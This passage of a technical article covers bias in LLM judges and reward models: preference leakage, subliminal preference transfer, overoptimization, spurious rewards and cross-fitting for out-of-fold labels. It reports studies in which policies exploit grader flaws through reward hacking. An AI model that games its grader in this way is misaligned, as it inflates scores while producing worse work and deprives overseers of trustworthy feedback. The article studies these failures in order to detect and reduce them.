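Telling a judge to be impartial didn't help either. In a separate test on human-labeled comparisons, GPT-4 wrongly favored one group of answers 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected them, and the gap was 18.3 points when it was warned against bias. Adjusting the verdicts according to GPT-4's errors on similar, held-out comparisons reduced the gap to 7.3 points. But the paper describes the favored answers as coming from models trained on GPT-4's output in one place and from GPT-4 itself in another, so some of this bias may be self-preference.

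In the first version of the paper, the leakage score also varied by subject, from 7.7% on mathematics questions to 21.0% on writing and 31.4% on programming. The researchers attribute this to subjectivity, since a judge's own preferences matter more when there is no single right answer. That explanation fits programming less well, because programs are often easy to test. Leakage may be higher there because programming answers contain many visible choices, such as comments, variable names and the amount of explanation around the code.

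### Judges that learn another judge's taste

A judge can inherit a preference just as a student model that writes answers can. Many teams train small judges on a stronger model's verdicts because small judges are cheaper to run. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges trained this way come to favor the stronger model's own answers.

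One copy of Mistral 7B was trained on GPT-4's labels and written feedback for a set of response pairs, and another on GPT-3.5 Turbo's for the same pairs. Both were then tested on pairs in which GPT-4 had been told to write the worse answer, for example by including factual errors or drifting off topic.

| Training pairs | Labels used | Accuracy, taught by GPT-3.5 | Accuracy, taught by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
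| AutoJ-pairwise | All | 26.9% | 18.2% |
| AutoJ-pairwise | Only where both teachers agreed | 23.0% | 18.0% |
| Preference Collection | All | 31.4% | 25.3% |
| Preference Collection | Only where both teachers agreed | 32.0% | 24.7% |

Judges trained on GPT-4's output chose GPT-4's deliberately bad answers more often than the other judges did, even though they agreed with people slightly more on ordinary comparisons. A team choosing a judge by its overall agreement with people would therefore have picked the more biased one. Both kinds of judge did far worse than guessing, so many judges with no special link to GPT-4 would also have chosen these bad answers. Only the difference between the two columns, about 5 to 9 points, is inherited preference.

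The rows with agreed labels show that the bias can pass through written feedback as well as through the choices themselves, because both judges learned the same verdicts there and only the explanations differed. In one example, GPT-4 praised features typical of its own answers, such as extensive citations. The judge trained on GPT-4's feedback favored another answer's vividness and depth of knowledge and overlooked that the answer was off topic.

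Some preferences can pass between models through text that shows no sign of them. In an effect called subliminal learning, researchers prompt a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and train a student model on those numbers. The student sometimes starts naming cats as its favorite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), titled after a common method of fine-tuning with fewer resources, notes that earlier studies found the effect in several GPT, Qwen and Gemma models. If subtle grading preferences can pass between models this way, removing a teacher's visible style from training data won't necessarily remove the teacher's influence.

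Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a judge's scores alone can move a student model's preferences toward the judge's. Small student models wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge prompted or fine-tuned to prefer one animal scored the lists by the probability it assigned them. The students never trained on anything the judge wrote. In 17 of 46 valid settings, the student's preference moved measurably toward the judge's animal, compared with a student whose judge preferred a different one.

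The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. In several settings, which animals the students named hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that leakage was weaker between more distantly related models, although the two experiments measure different things.

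### Newer judges and other explanations

The judges in the main leakage experiments all date from 2024, and current models may behave differently. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few tests on recent models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 coaching examples for dental hygiene students. The team trained two small models, Granite 4.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of these examples. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then graded the small models' answers on seven criteria.

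If the Claude judge favored models trained on Claude's writing, its scores should have risen relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the training set grew, for both students. They didn't rise for both students on any criterion. On correctness, Claude's scores were higher than GPT-6.1 Sol's by a margin that grew from 0.059 to 0.168 points for the Qwen student, on a scale of 0 to 1, but shrank from 0.200 to 0.148 for the Granite student. Of the 14 changes, three were clearly in the predicted direction, six were clearly in the opposite direction, and five were too small to classify.

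This is weak evidence that newer judges are free of leakage. Even the smallest training set consisted entirely of Claude's writing, so the students may have learned its style before the first measurement. Li and colleagues instead varied the teacher's share of the data and compared students of different teachers. The Claude judge was also a newer version than the Claude teacher, which is closer to the "same series" row, where leakage was only 8.9%. GPT-6.1 Sol is a poor baseline because it graded unusually on several criteria.

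The original effect has held up in several tests by the same researchers. Student models trained and tested in Chinese had an average leakage score of 32.1%, compared with 25.7% in English. When the team resampled the Arena-Hard questions 10,000 times, the scores for both pairs involving Gemini were significantly above zero. These tests make random error an unlikely explanation, but they used the same method and mostly the same judges, so they are no substitute for independent replication.

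Evidence from other groups mostly concerns whether judges favor their own model family, rather than models trained on their output. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found only small family preferences among its judges, and Qwen 72B favored its own family 2.78 percentage points less than other judges did. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models, cites preference leakage as a reason to exclude judges from the same vendor as the model being tested.

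The effect on public rankings is also uncertain. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, with LMArena, where people vote. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT output, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena. That gap is small for lists that share about 40 models, it comes from only three old models, and many other differences between the two rankings could explain it.

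As with self-preference, the judges may also have different standards. If Gemini gives thorough answers higher scores, its student will learn to write them and score well with Gemini. GPT-4o may score brief answers higher and prefer its own student just as consistently. The leakage score would then be high even if each judge applied its standard fairly to every model. Human judgments could show which standard readers share, but the main experiment has them for only 100 questions.

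Even when a model's grading standard is reasonable, its scores are less informative if it also produced the student model's training data. A high score partly reflects that the student learned to write like the grader, which the developer already knew from the training data.

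## What happens when a model is trained on the distorted grades

During reinforcement learning, a policy learns to write more responses like the ones its grader overrates. The grader may overrate those too, so a single grading error can become a pattern in the policy's responses. Such patterns shape the data that trains the next grader.

### How one wrong label spreads

Suppose a policy answers customer complaints in two equally good ways. It writes a short reply nine times in ten and opens with a long apology the rest of the time. The reward model memorized one worker's choice of an apologetic reply and now scores all long apologies too high.

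*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) describes a simple policy update. It multiplies the probability of each option by an exponential of its advantage (how far its score is above or below average) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If each update multiplies the odds of an apology by 1.65, the share of apologies rises from 10% to 15% after one update, 58% after five and 94% after ten. The average reward rises with each update, but the replies are no better than before.

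Even a tiny scoring error can have a large effect under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm that divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the earlier example, where seven responses score 0 and an overrated one scores 2, the overrated response gets an advantage of about 2.6. If it scored only 0.02, its advantage would still be about 2.6, because the division cancels out the size of the error. In practice the other seven scores vary too, which reduces the effect of a small error. Some versions of GRPO skip the division, including the one in *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026).

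The team may then collect new comparisons from the updated policy, but the longer it waits, the fewer of them can reveal the error. When 94% of replies are apologies, about 89% of the pairs contain two apologies, and only 11% compare an apology with a short reply. If the team had collected the comparisons after five updates, 49% would have compared the two styles.

People labeling the new pairs would choose each style about half the time, so the next reward model could learn that an apology adds nothing. If the old grader labeled them instead, it would choose the apology nearly every time, and the next reward model would learn a general rule from one label the old grader had memorized.

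Bai and colleagues had to deal with this loss of variety when they retrained their models each week. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses more alike, so they collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

### Memorization and overoptimization

Memorization and overoptimization both produce wrong grades, and people often confuse them. In memorization, the grader misgrades items it trained on because it memorized noise in their labels. In overoptimization, the policy finds new outputs that the grader misgrades, and the grader may never have trained on anything similar.

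Overoptimization can begin without any memorization. Suppose a policy writes 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The responses' true quality and the grader's errors vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the chosen response scores about 2.5 points above the mean, but its true quality is only about 1.25 points above. The rest is error, because choosing the highest score also favors responses that the grader overrates. Quality still improves in this example, but it stalls or falls when the highest scores come mostly from error, which is more likely when the grader has no training data on responses that score so high.

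Many of the policies that Bai and colleagues trained for an early version of their assistant gave the same exaggerated answers to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The policies' harmlessness scores had risen to the top of the range in the reward model's training data. That data contained little about what an excellent answer to a harmful request looks like, because workers had picked the more harmful of two replies. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

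Collecting more of the same data would reduce memorization but would not necessarily prevent overoptimization. A reward model usually trains on responses from the starting policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues mathematically that even with unlimited comparisons of those responses, the reward model that fits them best is generally not the one that best fits what the policy writes later. The argument assumes that the reward model can't represent human preferences perfectly, so it has to be more accurate on some responses than on others.

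Their remedy gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble the policy's current writing. The weight of each pair is:

weight = [p_now(winner) × p_now(loser)] / [p_start(winner) × p_start(loser)]

Here p_now and p_start are the probabilities that the current and starting policies give to each response. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting one to write the winner and twice as likely to write the loser, the pair counts six times. Periodically retraining the reward model with these weights led to better policies than standard methods on a summarization task and a chatbot task, without new labels.

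This remedy could make memorization worse, although Ackermann and colleagues did not set out to test that. As the policy changes, a few old pairs may receive most of the weight, and the reward model then depends heavily on their individual labels. Reducing the largest weights would help, but it would also make the correction less complete.

Training a judge can create the same need for an up-to-date grader. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the policy is an LLM judge, and a second model scores its critiques. As the judge's critiques changed during training, the scores became less accurate, so the researchers kept retraining the second model on critiques that they could compare with human ones.

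### Two graders from two halves of the data

In 2022, Bai and colleagues looked for overoptimization with an experiment that needed no new human labels. They split their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained policies against one reward model, the training grader, and scored those policies with the other, the held-out grader, which played no part in training them.

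The researchers trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter grader. In another, each policy trained against a grader of its own size. Held-out graders of all seven sizes scored every policy, which gave 49 evaluations per set. Scores from different graders don't share a zero point, so the researchers first subtracted each grader's average score on a shared set of several thousand samples.

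The two graders agreed closely early in training. With the largest graders, they agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the held-out grader gave lower scores than the other. Larger graders were more robust than smaller ones, and policies trained against small graders eventually scored poorly with the 52-billion-parameter grader.

Bai and colleagues conclude that the policy had overoptimized against the training grader, but they caution that the experiment isn't conclusive because the two graders may share failures. In the earlier example with 16 responses, a held-out grader whose errors were independent of the training grader's would score the winner 1.25 points above the mean, which matches the winner's true quality. If the two graders' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the held-out grader would score the winner about 1.9 points above the mean, and half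 of the inflation would go undetected. Some correlation seems likely in Bai and colleagues' experiment, because both graders learned from the same pool of workers and started from similar language models.

Memorization might also explain part of the gap, because neither the policy nor the training grader had used the held-out half of the data. But overoptimization is probably the main cause, because the scores agreed at the start, when the policy's writing was closest to the responses in the training data and memorized labels should have had the most influence. However, the comparison used average scores, which could hide memorization because it raises some scores and lowers others.

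The experiment is also old, and its policies were limited to 32 tokens per response. Its most useful contribution is its design, which any team with enough comparisons can copy.

### Reusing the reward model's prompts

Many teams, including Bai and colleagues, train the policy on prompts that were also used to train the reward model. This could harm the policy if memorized responses distort the reward model's scores for new ones. It could also help, because a reward model may be more accurate on the kinds of prompts it was trained on.

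Bai and colleagues produced their machine-written prompts by giving a language model about ten good human queries and asking for more. During reinforcement learning, the policy needed about as many samples to improve on these prompts as on the original ones. This is mild evidence that familiar prompts make little difference, but it concerns how fast the policies learned, not how good they were at the end, and a policy can gain reward quickly by exploiting a grader's mistakes.

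In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the final policies trained with four reward models. The reward models had 13 billion or 70 billion parameters and were trained either on the public dataset UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture that included it. The researchers used each reward model to train two 13-billion-parameter policies, one on about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and the other on the same number of prompts with extra math and coding questions mixed in. The table gives each policy's average score across 11 benchmarks.

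| Reward model | UltraFeedback prompts | Mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, trained on UltraFeedback | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13B, trained on the mixture | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, trained on UltraFeedback | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, trained on the mixture | 61.8 | 61.1 |

Training on the familiar prompts gave slightly better results in all four comparisons. The gap was much larger in a later test with a Llama 3 policy, 65.8 against 58.9, mostly because the policy trained on mixed prompts did far worse at reasoning and truthfulness.

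These results don't isolate the effect of reuse, because the mixed prompts also covered different subjects. The subject clearly mattered when Ivison and colleagues trained policies on prompts from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, these prompts raised the best policy's GSM8K score from 46% to 62%. The weakest reward model did worse with any prompts other than the UltraFeedback ones it had been trained on, perhaps because it couldn't judge unfamiliar questions well.

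New prompts can also give a policy more chances to exploit its grader. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at ByteDance to improve a policy by adding 5 million new prompts to an existing 1 million. The addition did not improve performance, which peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

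The ByteDance grader compared each response with a reference answer, with 0.5 meaning the two were equally good. About 90% of the new prompts produced scores above 0.5. When the researchers read the high-scoring responses, they found that many were worse than the reference and had scored well through reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the grader. Hacking was more common and more severe at higher scores. The team then kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts. Together with a training schedule that put coding and math first, this selection raised the policy's score by 1.1 points on one of their test sets.

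Neither of these studies isolates the effect of reusing prompts. Shen and colleagues changed the number and sources of the prompts, and their analysis of scores covered only the new ones. A direct test would be to split one set of prompts randomly in half, train a reward model on comparisons from one half, and then train a separate policy on each half. People could judge both policies on a separate set of prompts. Any difference would come from the reward model's exposure to the prompts rather than their subject matter.

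### Models that grade their own answers

In self-rewarding training, a model writes several answers to a prompt, grades them and trains on the grades. The updated model then repeats the process. This method is appealing because it needs no human labels or stronger model.

A model's general preference for its own writing does little harm here, because it applies to every answer in the group and cancels out. But a preference for its most typical answers still affects their relative grades. If judges favor predictable text, according to the perplexity account of self-preference, a self-grading model will reward its most predictable answers and make them even more predictable.

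Majority voting is a simple way for a model to label its own data. The model answers a math problem many times, and training rewards whichever answer was most common. Suppose the model gives the right answer to one problem 40% of the time and a particular wrong answer 25% of the time. For a second problem, these figures are reversed. Training on the majority answers could raise its accuracy to 100% on the first problem and lower it to 0% on the second. Average accuracy would rise from 32.5% to 50%, but the model would now give the same wrong answer to the second problem every time, so further rounds of voting would not correct it.

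Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such labels in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open math model, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer. They then replaced the correct answers with progressively worse sources of reward. The table shows the gains on the MATH-500 benchmark, where the model scored 49.4% before training.

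| The program rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own majority answer, from 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that had won the majority vote | 24.1 |
| Half of all responses, at random | 21.4 |
| Any response with an answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Given the other rows, the 27.1-point gain is not strong evidence for self-labeling. Random rewards contain no information about the answers, yet they produced most of the same gain. The majority labels added at most a few points beyond that, and even labels chosen for being wrong did better than random ones.

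The gains also depended on the model. OLMo 2, another open model, improved substantially only with correct answers. Shao and colleagues tested test-time reinforcement learning, which trains on the test questions and updates the majority answers as the model changes. It worked well on Qwen models but often produced no gain on others.

Human judgments are a more reliable test of whether AI feedback works. In the RLAIF experiments by Lee and colleagues, human raters liked policies trained on AI labels about as much as policies trained on human labels. A policy could also improve when the grader was the same model the policy started from. Since people judged the results, the grader's preference for its own output could not have inflated them. But that grader stayed fixed, so the experiments don't show what happens when a model's grading changes over many rounds.

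A self-grading model needs outside information to correct its mistakes. For tasks without checkable answers, the ByteDance grader compared each response with a reference answer. The policy's starting version wrote several answers, and a reward model chose the best one as the reference. Shen and colleagues found this setup the easiest to exploit. A grader that had the true answers was harder to exploit, and programs that checked the work directly, for example by running code, were the hardest.

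Checking a judge's verdicts may not be enough if its reasoning is also used for training. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, 20% to 30% of correct verdicts from leading judges came with flawed critiques. With only two responses to choose from, a judge can easily pick the better one for a bad reason, and rewarding the verdict alone then reinforces that reason too.

### Why random rewards seemed to work

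In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, rewards were random, so the policy could not learn from them which responses were better. The researchers attribute the gains to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%. The limit for a token at 85% would be 102%, which no probability can reach, so clipping never restrains its rise. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping restrains the increases of unlikely tokens more than those of likely ones, so over many updates the policy does more of what it already tended to do.

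For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such tendency was to write Python code while solving problems, even though it couldn't run the code. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. Before training, the model was right in 60.9% of answers with code and 28.0% of those without. If those accuracies had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised the overall score by only 11.5 points, from 49.4% to 60.9%, which is about half the gain that random rewards produced.

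Contamination may explain much of the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each benchmark problem and counted how often the models wrote the remainder exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
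| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, so it had evidently memorized many answers along with the questions. Training that makes likely outputs even more likely would help it produce those answers more reliably. The gains mostly fit this account. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised the score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, the rewards not based on correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. A gain of 4.5 points is equivalent to little more than one of the test's 30 questions.

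To test the explanation on problems that Qwen couldn't have memorized, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps. Only accurate rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and produced small gains at most, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach new skills, but long arithmetic is quite different from the problems in MATH-500. The model was also less certain of its tokens in the ten-step problems, so clipping had fewer strong tendencies to amplify, whether or not they came from memorization.

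Some of the apparent improvement was due to prompt format. The Qwen base models scored much lower on questions in the official chat format than on questions in plain text. Wu and colleagues found that much of the gain on MATH-500 only brought the model back to the level it had reached with plain text.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorized answers and reports the same pattern in the newer Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo. Minerva Math was one of the two benchmarks whose scores changed most, even though Wu and colleagues had found that Qwen could complete almost none of its problems. The model may have memorized those answers without memorizing the exact questions, or something other than contamination may have raised the score.

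Chen and colleagues dispute both main explanations for the gains from random rewards, which are clipping bias and contamination. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to be a useful learning signal, and say that it mainly makes the policy's outputs less varied. They also report gains in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen-Math can't explain. But their tests relied mainly on MATH-500, and some of the models were distilled, so they may have picked up memorized material from their teacher models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

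Whatever the cause, a contaminated policy can make a worthless grader look useful. Baroian and Berger found experiments with a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model so misleading that they warn against testing training methods on this model family alone. A team that trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a new grader should also train a copy with random rewards. If the grader produces a 25-point gain on MATH-500 and random rewards produce 21 points, only the 4-point difference is evidence that the grades helped.

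## Cross-fitting: labeling each example with a grader that never saw it

A grader can't repeat a label it never trained on. The simplest approach is to train a grader on half of a dataset and have it label the other half, but this relabels only half of the examples. Cross-fitting covers the whole dataset by training several graders, each with a different part of the data left out, and having each grader label the part it didn't see.

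### The procedure

1. Split the data into K parts of equal size, called folds.
2. Train K graders, each on every fold but one.
3. Have each grader label the fold it left out.
4. Train the final model on the whole dataset with these labels.

With 10,000 examples and five folds, each grader trains on 8,000 examples and labels the other 2,000. Together, the five graders give every example an out-of-fold label, meaning one from a grader that did not train on it. The final model might be a reward model, a policy or a smaller copy of the grader.

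The idea is older than language models. David Wolpert's stacked generalization (1992) trains a second model to combine the predictions of several others. If those predictions were for the models' own training data, the second model would learn to rely on whichever model had memorized the most, so Wolpert used predictions for examples the models hadn't been trained on. Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018) used cross-fitting in double machine learning, an econometric method that can estimate, for example, how much a training course raises wages. Flexible models predict wages and enrollment from people's backgrounds, and the method estimates the course's effect from what those predictions leave unexplained. A model that had memorized everyone's wages would leave almost nothing unexplained, so each person's predictions come from models trained on other people.

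### How shared data harms the student

In *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference*, Dao, Kamath and colleagues (2021) applied cross-fitting to distillation. Their teacher trains on labeled examples and then gives each example a set of probabilities, which the student learns to match. Let p₀ be the true probability of a label, p̂ the teacher's estimate, and n the number of examples. If teacher and student share their data, the student's squared error has an upper bound of roughly this form:

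student error ≤ C × [δ²(teacher and student) + average of (p̂ − p₀)²]

C is a constant. The second term is the teacher's own error on new data. The first term, δ², measures how easily the models could fit random noise in n examples. It depends on the teacher's whole model class, meaning every teacher that training could have produced, because the teacher was itself fitted to the noise in these labels. With K folds, the bound becomes:

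student error ≤ C × [δ²(student only, n/K examples) + average of (p̂ − p₀)² across the K teachers]

The bound no longer depends on the complexity of the teacher's class, because each teacher is already fixed when it reaches the examples it labels. For many kinds of models, δ² is proportional to d × log(n) / n, where n is the number of examples and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the model class can label in every possible way. Suppose d is 10,000 for the teacher and 100 for the student, and there are 100,000 examples. Leaving out constants, the first term is about 1.15 with shared data and 0.05 with five folds. Only the ratio between them is meaningful, and it is about 23, even though the second bound counts only a fifth of the examples.

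Because a high upper bound doesn't prove that the student does badly, Dao and colleagues also construct a problem in which a student that shares its teacher's data keeps a substantial error however much data it gets, while the cross-fitted student's error shrinks toward zero.

As a simpler case, suppose every example has a 70% chance of the label "yes", and the teacher has memorized its training labels, giving each a probability of 99.9%. The student can only give one answer for all examples, and it learns by averaging the teacher's log-odds. These are +6.9 for the 70% of examples labeled "yes" and −6.9 for the rest. The average is about 2.8, so the student gives "yes" a probability of 94%. More data won't help, because the mix of labels stays the same. An out-of-fold teacher that had learned the 70% rate would give log-odds of about 0.85 for every example, and the student would answer 70%.

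The harm depends on whether the student averages log-odds or probabilities. If it averaged probabilities, it would get about 70% even from the memorizing teacher, so the teacher's labels would do no damage but would add nothing to the original ones. Differences between reward-model scores are log-odds, so the risk is greater for a team that trains a small reward model to copy a larger one's scores on the larger one's training data.

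### Teachers that are too simple

Cross-fitting addresses teacher overfitting but not underfitting, which occurs when a teacher is too simple or has trained too little. All K teachers then make much the same mistake, and each has slightly less data than a single teacher would. For this problem, Dao and colleagues add a loss correction that brings back the original label. When the student fits log-probabilities, its target becomes:

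target = log p̂ + γ × (y − p̂)

Here y is 1 if the example has the label and 0 if not, and γ sets the strength of the correction. At full strength, γ is 1/p̂. Suppose a teacher assigns 80% probability to a label that is right 90% of the time. Without correction, the target is log 0.8, or −0.22. With full correction, the average target is −0.22 + 0.1/0.8, or about −0.10, a probability of 91%.

Full correction becomes unstable when p̂ is very small. If a teacher gives a label a probability of 0.1% and the label occurs anyway, the target jumps by 999. Dao and colleagues therefore choose a weaker γ that balances the teacher's bias against this instability. On images, a moderate correction improved the student, but too strong a correction sharply reduced its accuracy. The correction works best with out-of-fold teachers, because a teacher that has memorized y leaves almost no gap between y and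 p̂ to correct.

The team tested both changes on five tabular datasets and one image dataset. On data from the credit-scoring company FICO, the teacher was a random forest of 500 decision trees, and the students had between 1 and 40 trees. Ten-fold cross-fitting raised the students' AUC by up to 4 points over ordinary distillation. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. In a separate test, the team limited the depth of the teacher's trees to make it underfit. Loss correction then helped consistently, and some students did better than their teacher.

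On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, cross-fitting and loss correction together raised the student's accuracy by up to 1.5%, and cross-fitting helped most with the deepest teachers. But the researchers turned off the random flips and crops that normally limit overfitting, so a team with a well-trained teacher should expect a smaller gain.

### Tables and Vietnamese text

Two projects from 2026 use out-of-fold labels to make small, fast models. *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) uses large models as teachers. These teachers read an entire labeled table as input and then predict the labels of new rows. If a row to be labeled is already in that table, the teacher can copy its label. On a typical five-class problem, the teachers spread their probability over two or three classes for new rows but put more than 99.9% on the recorded label for rows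 in the input. An LLM judge with graded examples in its prompt has the same problem if a team asks it to grade those examples.

Cross-fitting takes little compute here because leaving out a fold only requires leaving its rows out of the input. Across 153 datasets, students of the best teacher reached an average AUC of 0.882, compared with 0.872 for the same kind of model trained on the original labels. On 20 datasets, students did equally well whether Tanna and colleagues used 3, 5 or 10 folds.

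Tanna and colleagues call out-of-fold labeling mandatory for such teachers, but they used it in all their component tests, so the tests don't show its effect. On five small datasets in those tests, students trained only on the original labels had an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.829 for students trained on a mixture of original and out-of-fold labels. When the original labels are reliable, partly replacing them with a teacher's probabilities may not help.

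Tran, Tran and colleagues (2026) used the method for *GoiBERT*, a pair of small language models for Vietnamese. For each task, they split the training data into five folds and fine-tuned five copies of CafeBERT, a model with 559 million parameters. Each copy trained on four folds and labeled the remaining one. The students, with 26 million and 49 million parameters, then trained on a blend of the original and out-of-fold labels. Adding the out-of-fold labels improved results by 0.9 to 3.0 points in five of six settings and lowered them by 0.6 points in the other. These comparisons show that CafeBERT was a useful teacher, but they don't test whether a single CafeBERT that labeled its own training data would have been worse. Tran and colleagues describe the resources needed to train five teachers per task as "substantial", although the teachers need to be trained only once.

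### Finding wrong labels

Out-of-fold graders can also check the labels they are given. Suppose 250 of 1,000 preference pairs are mislabeled, which is plausible given the estimates for HH-RLHF. One grader has memorized every label, while graders trained by cross-fitting pick the better response 80% of the time, whether or not the label is right.

| Recorded label | Pairs | Disputed by the memorizing grader | Disputed by the out-of-fold graders |
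|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 750 | 0 | 150 |
| Wrong | 250 | 0 | 200 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **0** | **350** |

The memorizing grader is useless for finding the mistakes. The out-of-fold graders flag 350 examples, including 200 of the 250 mistakes. The other 150 are false alarms, so 57% of the flags are correct.

Removing the disputed pairs leaves a lower error rate than flipping their labels. If the team flips all 350 labels, it corrects 200 and spoils 150, which leaves 200 wrong labels out of 1,000. This is the same as replacing every label with the graders' choice, so the new error rate is the graders' own 20%. If the graders were right less than 75% of the time, flipping would make the dataset worse. If the team instead removes the 350 pairs, 50 of the remaining 650 labels are wrong, or 7.7%.

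Disputes are more accurate when the team counts only the graders' confident verdicts. Suppose the graders are confident about half of the pairs and right on 95% of those, and right on 65% of the rest, which still averages 80%. Their confident verdicts dispute about 138 labels, of which about 119 are wrong. The share of disputes that are correct rises from 57% to 86%, but the team now finds fewer than half of the wrong labels.

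Confident learning, a method that Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang published in 2021, chooses such cases systematically. It sets a threshold for each label, equal to the average out-of-fold probability that the model gives that label on examples that have it. If the threshold for "first response is better" is 75%, a pair labeled "second response is better" counts as a likely mistake only if its out-of-fold grader gives the first response at least 75%. Separate thresholds keep a model that is generally overconfident about one label from flagging too many examples as mislabeled versions of it.

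Real graders rarely memorize everything they were trained on. For *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs in different orders. For about 25% of those pairs, the models' average score still favored the response that the worker had rejected. *RLTHF* adopted this approach, flipping disputed labels with a model that had trained on all of them. A grader can still find many mistakes in its own training data, but not the ones it has memorized.

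Wang and colleagues also scored pairs from a separate validation set and had GPT-4 label them again. They sorted the pairs by how strongly the reward models favored the recorded choice. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs at the top, 54.4% of those with scores near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 at the bottom. This is good evidence that when reward models strongly favor the other response on pairs they weren't trained on, the recorded label is usually doubtful, provided that GPT-4 doesn't share too many of the reward models' mistakes.

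The calculation with 1,000 pairs is probably optimistic, because graders and labelers tend to make errors on the same pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, and graders are likely to struggle with the same ones. If the graders still get 800 pairs right, but only 150 of those are among the 250 with wrong labels, they would miss 100 labeling mistakes instead of 50.

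Cross-fitting also can't reveal an error that runs through the whole dataset. If workers consistently prefer longer answers regardless of quality, each grader learns that preference from the folds it trains on and then agrees with the biased labels in the fold it grades. Cross-fitting is best at finding isolated mistakes, because it only removes the effect of an example's own label.

### Splitting preference data

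As with a held-out set, a team should keep all preference pairs that share a prompt in one fold. Otherwise, the grader that labels the pair A and B may have trained on pairs where A beat C and C beat B, and it can then infer the label that was meant to be withheld.

Conversations cause a similar leak. In Anthropic's helpfulness data, a conversation continued from the reply the worker chose, so the text of a later comparison shows which reply won an earlier one. The textbook *Natural Language Processing* (2026) recommends splitting preference data by prompt or conversation, which keeps such pairs together. To find labels that reflect one worker's unusual taste, the team should also keep each worker's pairs in one fold, as Verhoeven and colleagues did when they measured memorization.

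Even a careful split can put near-duplicates in different folds, because two copies of the same prompt may have different identifiers. The team should remove the extra copies or keep all the copies in one fold. Tran and colleagues, for instance, removed any training passage that shared a run of 13 tokens with their test data, though such a search misses paraphrases.

Because the graders' scores don't share a zero point, the team should combine probabilities or score differences within pairs instead of raw scores.

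A team could also use the folds during reinforcement learning, when many policies train on prompts that the reward model has already trained on. It would keep all K graders and score the responses to each prompt with the grader that wasn't trained on that prompt. Differences between the graders' zero points would cancel, because algorithms such as GRPO compare only responses to the same prompt. This would keep old labels from directly influencing the new scores, but it wouldn't prevent overoptimization, since the graders would still share many weaknesses.

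The main drawback of cross-fitting is the computation needed for training. Each of the K graders trains on a share (K − 1)/K of the data, so training them all takes K − 1 times as much computation as training one grader on everything.

| Folds | Data used by each grader | Training cost, compared with one ordinary grader |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1× |
| 3 | 67% | 2× |
| 5 | 80% | 4× |
| 10 | 90% | 9× |

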